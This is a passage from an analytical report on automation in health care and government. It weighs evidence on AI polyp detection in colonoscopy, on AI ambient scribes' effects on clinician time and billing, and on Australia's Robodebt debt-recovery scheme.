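|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Bowel cancers that appear after the colonoscopy | 34 | 23 | 11 fewer (22 fewer to 12 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Cases of bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

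If the central estimates are right, the software prevents about 13% of bowel cancers (11 of 82), which would be a considerable benefit for a small change to an existing procedure. The entire reduction is in cancers that appear after the colonoscopy. The other 48 cancers are the same in both columns.

The model's weak point is its assumption that a higher adenoma detection rate lowers cancer risk as much when software causes the increase as when a better endoscopist does. It does not test whether finding more adenomas with software prevents cancer. If most of the extra adenomas are harmless, the true benefit is smaller than the estimated 11.

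The estimate also depends on the choice of observational study. With the older rule of 3% lower risk per percentage point, a rise of 8 points would reduce the 34 later cancers to about 27 (34 × 0.97⁸), preventing 7 cancers instead of 11. But a small adenoma can take more than ten years to become cancer, so some of the benefit may come after the period the model covers.

### Follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer avoided

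People with adenomas often have to come back for *surveillance*, which means further colonoscopies every few years to look for new growths. The AGA's guideline, Sultan (2025), in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, uses the model's three main figures per 10,000 people: 11 fewer cancers, 2 fewer deaths and 635 more intensive surveillance colonoscopies. Dividing them gives

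635 / 11 ≈ 58 surveillance colonoscopies per cancer avoided

635 / 2 ≈ 318 surveillance colonoscopies per death avoided

These figures probably underestimate the number of colonoscopies. The 635 in Bretthauer and colleagues' table are people, and some would need more than one colonoscopy in ten years. If each had two, the figures would double to about 115 colonoscopies per cancer and 635 per death.

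The ratios are also much less certain than they look, because the model's estimates range from 0 to 35 cancers prevented per 10,000 people. There would be only 18 extra surveillance colonoscopies for each cancer prevented at the top of that range, but the extra procedures would have no benefit at the bottom.

For each surveillance colonoscopy, patients have to empty their bowels with laxatives, usually lose a day to the procedure, and face some anxiety and risk. According to Healio (2025), the AGA panel expected most of the additional surveillance to result from finding small adenomas with little potential to become cancer.

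The health service also has to find appointments for the extra 635 people, who increase the number under surveillance by 24% from 2,645. If the endoscopy clinic is the bottleneck, they will lengthen the wait for everyone, including patients whose stool test has just found blood and who are more likely to have cancer. The model's results do not include waiting times, so they could miss this harm.

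Much of the burden depends on the follow-up rules. When Hsu and colleagues applied American guidelines to their patients, the software increased the share due back in three to five years from 7.2% to 10.4%. Under European guidelines, the share due back in three years barely changed, at 18.4% with the software and 17.9% without it. A country could therefore keep the extra detection and avoid many of the extra procedures by waiting longer after finding only tiny adenomas. The AGA wants guideline writers to reconsider the intervals as detection rises.

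### Three panels and one set of evidence

In March 2025, three expert panels published guidelines on the software, using almost the same evidence. The AGA and the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, collaborated on the review of trials (The Hospitalist, 2025), and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy used the *BMJ* panel's evidence tables.

The *BMJ* panel's guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), makes a weak recommendation against routine use. The European society made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6, and the AGA made no recommendation. A recommendation is "weak" when the panel thinks that the benefits and harms are close or the evidence is poor, and that sensible patients might choose differently.

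Part of the disagreement was about what patients want. The *BMJ* panel thought the burdens were likely to affect many patients and the benefits were small and uncertain. The European majority thought most well-informed patients would accept more follow-up for a chance of avoiding cancer. The *BMJ* panel had looked for studies of patients' preferences about this software and found no relevant ones, so neither panel had direct evidence for its view.

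The guesses may reflect who was on the panels. The *BMJ* panel had three patients, 11 health care providers and seven specialists in research methods. The European society chose its panel from members who knew colonoscopy well and were familiar with the software, and allowed only those without a financial interest to vote. People who look for polyps for a living may value finding more of them. But nearly a third of the European voters sided with the *BMJ* panel, so profession cannot fully explain the disagreement.

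The panels also responded differently to uncertainty. In AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, very low certainty about effects on cancer and deaths was a reason to make no recommendation, even though the association accepted the adenoma detection rate as an important surrogate. The European majority was willing to act on a possible benefit. The *BMJ* panel gave more weight to the burden of extra follow-up, which is better established than the benefit because it results from detecting more adenomas, whether or not removing them prevents cancer.

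Shahnaz Sultan, who helped write the AGA guideline, thinks later versions of the software could change the conclusion. "Right now, AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions," Sultan said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025). A version that found more of the flat growths endoscopists often miss would have a stronger case, even if it raised the detection rate by the same amount as current versions.

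None of the three panels fully took the health service's point of view. The *BMJ* and European panels asked what is best for a person who has already agreed to have a colonoscopy. By the model's central estimates, the software gives that person about a 1 in 900 chance of avoiding cancer, a 1 in 5,000 chance of avoiding death from cancer and a 1 in 16 chance of needing follow-up they would not otherwise have had. Many people would probably accept that trade-off if they trusted the first two numbers. A health service also has to consider what else its endoscopists could do with the time. The *BMJ* panel left costs, feasibility and fairness to later updates, and the AGA listed cost-effectiveness and access to colonoscopy among the gaps in the evidence.

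In March 2026, NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, allowed hospitals to use six of these programs for four years while their makers collect more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) says the programs could be cost-effective, but that this is uncertain because they mostly find smaller adenomas. The makers must provide evidence on the size and type of the adenomas found and on cancers that appear after colonoscopy. If they don't, NICE may withdraw its approval.

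### Effects on endoscopists' skill

The model assumes that the software changes only the colonoscopies in which endoscopists use it. But endoscopists who come to rely on it might find fewer adenomas when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in four Polish clinics.

The clinics introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial called ACCEPT, which switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done on "off" days in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists did both, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference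 of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Reliance on the software is a plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using it, perhaps because they were waiting for its detection box to appear. But three months is a short time for people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill, and other things changed in the same period.

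Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have worked faster. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for more than a third of the colonoscopies and had no record of how long endoscopists spent looking. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

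Another reason for caution is that endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with the software, below the original 28.4%. If they had lost only their unassisted skill, the software should have kept the rate at least as high as before. The lower rate suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas, although it could also be that endoscopists paid less attention on all days.

Although the detection rate fell, the average number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous growths, was nearly unchanged, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The study was too small to rule out a modest change, but any doubt that finding more tiny adenomas prevents cancer is also a reason to doubt that a fall in the detection rate harms patients.

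Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

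| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group, who had each done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found more polyps with the software. The experienced group gained nothing from it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest giving it mainly to trainees and endoscopists early in their careers. After the software was removed, neither group's results differed clearly from its results before the software was introduced.

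The Norwegian study contradicts the Polish one less directly than it seems to. The Polish endoscopists did some colonoscopies without the software while still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Relying on the software could make endoscopists less attentive for as long as they use it, with the effect fading after they stop. The Norwegian results also don't rule out some drop in detection. At the lower end of the confidence interval, the experienced group's detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced group had nearly a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a drop. Three of its seven members also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

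The Taiwanese trial is closer to the Polish situation because its endoscopists also worked with and without the software in the same period. Their detection rate without it was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second. This makes a gradual loss of skill less likely, but a drop in the first few weeks would not show up in the comparison. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI, the Polish one.

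How much a loss of unassisted skill would matter depends on how hospitals use the software. If it runs in every colonoscopy, that skill matters mainly when the equipment fails or an endoscopist moves to a clinic without it. If a hospital has the software in only half of its rooms, a six-point fall in the other rooms would outweigh a three-point gain in the rooms that use it.

### Trials that count cancers

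Only trials that follow people for years and count cancers can show whether finding the extra adenomas matters. In *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, Puig and Pellisé (2026) look to the ACCEPT trial for evidence on whether better detection reduces bowel cancer and deaths.

Such trials have to be very large. If the model's central estimates are correct, a trial would need nearly 200,000 participants and ten years of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 82 cancers per 10,000 people to 71 by the usual statistical standard. Detecting the fall in deaths from 15 to 13 would take more than a million participants. Counting only cancers that appear after the colonoscopy would reduce the number needed to about 75,000, because it would remove the random variation from the 48 cancers per 10,000 people that the software doesn't affect. Even that is more than twice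 the combined number of participants in the 44 trials that the panels relied on.

If using the software makes endoscopists worse at working without it, a trial that compares only days with and without the software will overstate its benefit. In the Polish clinics, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher on days with the software than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the clinics introduced it. Such a trial would report only the first difference. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising whole clinics, so that endoscopists in the comparison group never use the software. They would then need even more participants, because clinics differ in their patients and in the skill of their staff.

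Researchers could get an earlier answer by using cancer registries to compare hospitals that use the software with hospitals that don't. But hospitals that buy it may already have better endoscopists or more time per patient, so their cancer rates could differ even if the software did nothing. NICE's four-year period is also short for cancers that may take a decade to appear. The software tested in a ten-year trial will be out of date by the time the trial reports, but the result would still show whether removing more very small adenomas prevents cancer. The benefit of later versions that find more of these adenomas would depend on this too.

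## AI note-taking for clinicians and its effect on billing and spending

An *ambient scribe* is AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the United States, that note affects how much the consultation costs.

*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, describes how these tools work. Software detects and separates the voices in the room, and a language model turns the transcript into a summary or a structured note for the patient's record. The clinician then checks, corrects and signs the draft. Many scribes can also draft referral and discharge letters.

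Developers first sold AI scribes as a way to save time. American doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Minutes saved on notes are a local measure that doesn't show whether patients get appointments sooner or what the care costs.

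### From a note to a bill

American clinicians bill most office visits with one of a few standard codes. For a patient the clinic has seen before, these run from 99211 for the simplest visit to 99215 for the most complex. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* explains that the level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. The note is the evidence for the code, and some AI scribes also suggest which code to use.

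Suppose a patient comes in about high blood pressure and the doctor also adjusts the dose of a diabetes drug. If the doctor is in a hurry and writes only about the blood pressure, the note may support only billing code 99213. If an AI scribe records both problems, the note may support 99214, although the doctor did the same work.

Insurers likewise pay a set amount for each type of hospital stay, and more if the record lists complications or other illnesses. *Coding intensity* is how complex, and so how highly paid, a provider's billing codes are. *Upcoding* means billing for more than the care justifies. Coding intensity can rise without upcoding if the earlier codes were too low.

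### Time and burnout in randomised trials

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of working. Over two months, physicians assigned Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX the reduction was 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the reduction may have been larger in those visits.

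Physicians with either scribe also reported less exhaustion. On a scale from 0 to 4, their scores fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla relative to the control group, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance. DAX did at least as well as Nabla on exhaustion, even though only Nabla clearly saved time. Perhaps physicians are relieved not to type during a conversation, even if checking the draft takes as long as writing it. But they knew whether they had a scribe, and those who did may have reported feeling better partly because they expected to.

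The second trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, gave all 66 participants a scribe but randomly assigned them to start in week 1, 7 or 13, so the researchers could compare clinicians who had the scribe with those still waiting for it. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day (confidence interval 15 to 26 minutes).

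The Rethinking Clinical Trials (2026) summary of their talk also reports a 30-minute reduction in work outside clinic hours. That result is less secure, because the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of observations.

These trials are small, but they are better evidence than before-and-after studies such as *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*. That study had no comparison group, though burnout among its 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. A systematic review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the certainty of the evidence on time savings as low.

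Rotenstein and colleagues ran a much larger study, without randomisation, that compared 1,809 clinicians who had access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not at five American academic centres. They used *difference-in-differences*, which measures how much more one group changed than the other over the same period. Adopters spent 16 minutes less on notes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, but only 13 minutes less on the electronic record as a whole. They may have used some of the saved time to answer patients' messages or review records. Work outside clinic hours did not clearly change, and adopters saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

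Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that such small time savings are unlikely to fully explain the lower burnout in other studies. A Singapore study, Tan (2026), *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, suggests another possible reason. Observers timed nine clinicians in 169 consultations. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient with a scribe and 5.3 without, but the total time per patient hardly changed (13.2 minutes compared with 13.7). Clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation with the scribe and 70% without it, which patients may value even if they aren't seen sooner.

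*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study that linked scribes to slightly less writing time but longer notes, which could make more work for the other staff who read them. However, those staff may get the notes earlier. In 14 emergency departments, clinicians with a scribe finished notes 3.4 hours sooner for patients admitted to hospital, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*.

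### What one billing level is worth

Trilliant Health gives $10 to $40 as an example of the difference in payment between adjacent codes such as 99213 and 99214. The adopters in Rotenstein and colleagues' study had about 28 visits a week before they got a scribe, or about 1,260 over 45 working weeks. If every visit moved up one level at $40 each, the clinician would bring in $50,400 more a year. If one visit in ten moved up, the gain would be $5,040 at $40 each, or $1,260 at $10.

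An AI scribe costs $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota says in NIHCM Foundation's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*. If billing a visit one level higher brings in an extra $40, a clinic would cover this cost by moving up 90 to 150 visits a year, or 7% to 12% of the total. A clinic that doesn't want its doctors to see more patients therefore has a strong reason to hope for higher billing codes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky's *Policy brief* (2025) describes one company's funding announcement that promotes its scribe for its effect on revenue, whereas earlier marketing focused on saving doctors time.

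### Three studies of billing

Trilliant Health, a market research company that advises hospitals, insurers and drugmakers, examined insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced using ambient scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones.

The analysis cannot show that scribes caused the increase in the six systems, because it follows those systems over time without comparing them with systems that didn't use scribes. Trilliant Health's earlier work found that the share of visits billed as 99214 in physician offices generally rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so the six systems might have seen much of their increase without scribes. Scribes also spread mainly towards the end of the period, and new rules in 2021 changed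 how clinicians choose a billing level. Coding intensity for established patients kept rising after 2021 in every group of diagnoses, but the rules could still explain some of that rise, because clinicians may have taken years to adapt to them.

The $2.3 billion estimate comes from Blue Health Intelligence, a data company whose owners include the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). The association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* divides the total into $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The association says only that this spending "may be tied to" more aggressive coding with AI, and it does not explain how the outpatient figure was calculated.

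In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) compared the total cost of hospital stays in 2024–25 with what it would have been if the share of stays coded as complex had remained at its 2022–23 level. This would count a real increase in illness as a cost of coding. They also found that the share of complex stays rose by 13.1 percentage points in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest and by 4.2 points in the rest, which they see as a sign of changed coding practices. But hospitals chosen for fast growth will always show a larger rise than the others, whatever the reason. Their evidence of AI use comes from surveys and press releases, and they do not compare hospitals with and without the tools.

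Their best evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth. In the hospitals where this diagnosis increased most, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays in three years, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for health care finance professionals, replied in its *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat such anaemia with iron or simply monitor it, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. The hospitals with the largest increase may also have been catching up, since the others recorded the diagnosis in about 8% of stays throughout.

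Catching up cannot explain a rise to 12.3%, though. One insurer also audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%, and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. This looks like a serious problem there, although the insurer had a financial interest in the result. The anaemia code accounts for only an estimated $22 million, about 1% of the $2.3 billion.

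The study with the best comparison comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) applied difference-in-differences to 1.2 million visits with 1,565 UCSF physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. It counted relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, uses to price each service. Adopters gained 1.81 RVUs and 0.80 visits a week relative to other physicians, which UCSF reports as increases of 5.8% and 2.8%. At Medicare's 2025 prices, the extra RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per physician.

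Before these physicians adopted scribes, their billing followed the same trend as other physicians', which makes it more likely that the scribes caused the change. But physicians chose whether to use scribes, and those planning to see more patients may have been keener to start. The study also covers only one health system.

Roughly half of the extra revenue seems to come from more visits and half from higher-priced ones. The published percentages imply that adopters started with about 31 RVUs and 29 visits a week, or 1.1 RVUs per visit. At that rate, the extra 0.80 visits would add about 0.9 RVUs a week. Holmgren and colleagues also found an increase of 0.04 RVUs per visit, which would add about 1.1 over 29 visits. The two parts add up to slightly more than the total gain of 1.81 RVUs a week because the estimates come from different samples.

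The higher price per visit could reflect extra services, fuller notes or upcoding, and Holmgren considers the question open. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims than before, but this does not rule out upcoding, because an insurer that pays without reading the note would not notice it.

Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. Holmgren and colleagues estimate about $254 a month per physician, and Rotenstein and colleagues estimate $167 per clinician. The two studies partly overlap because both include UCSF. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports $1,004 a month per provider at one health system, and Wennberg and colleagues cite a developer that promises $13,000 a year. The two lower estimates use Medicare's prices, and neither amount would cover a $300 monthly subscription.

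### Fuller notes or higher bills for the same care

Hospitals' best argument for the higher payments is that the old notes left out work clinicians had done. Dai and colleagues say that busy clinicians commonly omit chronic illnesses and understate how complex their decisions were. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders helped assess how well 6,110 notes matched the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for other notes. If the earlier bills were too low, higher payments correct a mistake, and the clinics with the most complicated patients had been losing the most money. A fuller record may also prompt earlier treatment.

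The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that hospital patients have become sicker. It reports that a standard measure of their severity of illness rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, as the population aged and simpler care moved out of hospitals. However, hospitals calculate this measure from the disputed billing codes, so it cannot show whether patients or coding changed.

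Insurers can reasonably argue that AI scribes raise spending even when no one is upcoding. Suppose an insurer pays $90 for a simple visit and $130 for a complex one. Half of all visits are complex, but only 40% of all visits have notes that support the higher code, so the average payment is $106. If scribes then document every complex visit properly, the average rises to $110. The insurer now pays nearly 4% more for the same care, even though every bill is correct.

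Both sides can therefore be right about the same visit. The old prices applied to notes that were often incomplete, and nobody lowered the prices when the notes improved. Allison Oakes, Trilliant Health's chief research officer, asks in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* whether the billing rules now need to change.

Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because unrelated health systems or their suppliers would have had to conspire. This argument is weak because every developer sells to clinics that want more revenue, which could push all their products in the same direction without any agreement. An audit would be more informative, and Dai and colleagues recommend comparing random samples of recordings with the signed notes. This would reveal work that appears in the note but never took place, though it would not show whether the extra detail improved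 patients' health.

### Insurers' responses and the cost to both sides

Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the top two visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers use automated tools to cut payments without reading the medical record. Hospitals then have to appeal, and the association says insurers often reverse their decisions. These cuts could also reduce payments to clinics whose doctors have never used a scribe.

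Insurers also gain from coding intensity under Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. The hospital association cites an estimate by Medicare's official advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers. A detailed note from a scribe can therefore raise an insurer's costs for some patients and its revenue for others.

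Suppose a clinic can buy billing software for $1,000 a year that raises the payments it receives from an insurer by $5,000. The insurer can buy claims-review software for $1,000 that cuts those payments by $5,000. Each purchase is sensible on its own, but if both sides buy, the payments would stay the same and each side would have spent $1,000.

| Who buys software | Clinic | Insurer | Both together |
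|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the clinic | +$4,000 | −$5,000 | −$1,000 |
| Only the insurer | −$5,000 | +$4,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$2,000 |

Each does better by buying the software, whatever the other does. So both buy it, the payments end up where they started, and together they have spent $2,000. Appeals would add to the cost. Ercole's hospital wards hid their free beds for a similar reason. The example leaves out any relief a scribe brings to doctors, which could still make the scribe worth buying.

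In April 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute, drawing on a workshop with insurers and health care providers, concluded that AI was leading to more intensive coding and more disputes over approval for treatment. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios (*AI's unintended consequences*, 2026) that nobody currently has an incentive to use AI in ways that reduce this friction. She also said there was not yet good data for 2025, when AI scribes spread widely. A spokesperson for the insurers' trade group said insurers use AI responsibly to improve care and reduce costs.

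If insurers lower their basic rates to offset higher billing codes, a clinic without an AI scribe will earn less for the same work. Dai and colleagues worry most about small practices and clinics for poorer patients, which may be slow to adopt scribes. Patients pay too, through higher premiums or directly if their insurance has a large deductible. In Neprash's example, a scribe's note turns a preventive check-up into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient may find out only when the bill arrives.

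Some of the savings do not come at someone else's expense. Afshar and Baumann report that UW Health cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced its spending on the scribes by $4.4 million. The net saving is that amount minus the cost of the new software.

### A national study in Minnesota

Neprash and Paige Nong, also at the University of Minnesota, are leading a study that should separate some of these effects. McDill (2026) reports that it uses Medicare claims from across the United States to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes. The researchers plan to measure how many patients clinicians see, how intensively they code, and total and per-visit spending, and then to work out how much of any change in spending comes from extra visits and how much from higher codes. They expected to finish in December 2026.

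Studying many health systems should make the result depend less on one hospital's habits than the UCSF result does. If the systems adopted scribes at different times, the researchers can also compare early adopters with systems that had not yet started, which would help separate the effect of scribes from the general rise in coding. But claims contain only what clinicians billed, so a rise in visits billed as 99214 would look the same whether doctors were doing more, recording more of what they did, or exaggerating.

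### Saved minutes in the NHS

NHS doctors do not bill insurers by the complexity of each consultation, so fuller notes bring in little or no extra money. Dai and colleagues think recorded diagnoses could still affect some NHS payments, for example in primary care, but probably by less than in the United States. The main question in England is whether the time saved leads to more appointments, shorter waits or rest for staff.

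Jenny Shand and Steve Morris describe the first phase of a national evaluation in *Ambient voice technology in health care* (2026), published by the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity. Their review found consistent evidence that AI scribes reduce the time clinicians spend on notes. But few studies tracked how clinicians used that time, and only a handful assessed costs or effects on the wider system. They warn that without deliberate planning, saved time often becomes "breathing space rather than measurable throughput".

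Automation Anywhere's sponsored article *Moving beyond personal productivity to transform the entire NHS* cites "early evidence" of a saving of more than five minutes per NHS consultation. The company sells a different kind of automation, and the figure should be treated with caution. The clinicians in Singapore spent only 5.3 minutes per patient on documentation to begin with, and saved 0.8. At that rate, a clinic with 12 patients would free less than ten minutes, which is not enough for another appointment in many clinics.

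Small gains can still shorten waits if a clinic uses them to see more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues found a 1.7% increase in visits. If the hypothetical clinic with 9.5 arrivals a day raised its capacity by 1.7%, from 10 patients a day to 10.17, the mean time from joining the queue to leaving the clinic would fall from two days to about one and a half. The fall is this large only because that clinic is nearly full.

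If the doctors rest instead, productivity would appear to fall on NHS England's measure, because appointments would stay the same while the subscription slightly increased spending. The measure would not include the benefit of rest, which could be worth paying for, especially if it helps keep doctors in their jobs. Time savings among civil servants are hard to value for the same reason.

The next phase of the evaluation will study AI scribes at several NHS sites. Researchers will look at how staff and patients experience the scribes, whether the expected benefits appear, and how they affect costs. Researchers also need to measure the time clinicians spend checking drafts, because Shand and Morris say this checking could increase documentation work at first.

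## Government administration and the measures used to judge automation

Besides minutes saved, governments judge automation by measures such as the value of the debts a system identifies or the number of requests an office receives. These measures don't show whether people got the right amount of money or a fair answer. An Australian scheme that did well on the value of debts identified ended in refunds, court settlements and a public inquiry.

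### Debts raised by Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, popularly known as "Robodebt", to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so most people would not call it AI. But a learning system judged by the same measure could fail in the same way.

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determined their benefit for that fortnight. Robodebt compared these reports with tax office records, which gave a total for the whole year. It divided the annual total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, a method known as income averaging.

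Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. They correctly report no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging their income over the year makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, so the system calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income that never existed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the person appears to owe A$5,850 (13 × A$450).

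The annual total in this example is correct. Better tax records would not have fixed the problem, because the benefit depended on when people earned the money, which the total doesn't show. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the public inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. He had warned about averaging in 2017 but, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, found it hard to believe at the time that the government was doing it.

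People who received a debt notice had to show when they had earned the money. If they didn't respond, the government could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. Over four and a half years, the government used the scheme to claim A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The value of debts raised is a local measure, and a poor one, because false debts increase it as much as real ones. A system that raised more false debts would therefore have looked more successful.

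### What Robodebt cost

The scheme was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme had lost money. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, quoted the inquiry's figures of A$971 million for the total cost and A$565 million for the net cost. The difference implies that the scheme saved about A$406 million before costs.

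In 2020 the government also agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. More than half of the people who shared the interest received less than A$300 each.

After the inquiry, the claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each.

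Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The original debts, the first compensation payment and the new settlement add up to roughly that much, so the figure probably includes debts that the government refunded or cancelled. Including them would overstate the loss, because the government was never entitled to that money. Adding the new settlement to the inquiry's net cost gives about A$1.1 billion, or slightly more if the inquiry's figure leaves out the first compensation payment.

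Recipients of the notices suffered harm that these sums do not measure. Some went into extreme debt or went without food, and some died by suicide. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's finding that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

Many of the costs also came late, so an evaluation in 2017 could have counted the debts but not the refunds or the compensation. Some claimants have asked for an individual assessment of their losses, and their lawyers expect to start paying these claimants in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

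The evidence that Robodebt failed is unusually strong for a government programme. No comparison group is needed to show that averaging attributes income to people in periods when they did not earn it, and the government has repaid the money. It is less clear how many of the debts were partly real. Because governments do not hold inquiries into schemes that work, the case also can't show how often automation goes this badly wrong.

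A better measure, such as a count of false debts, might not have stopped the scheme, because officials under pressure to find savings for ministers might have ignored it. In the preface to the inquiry's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and wrote that public servants had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

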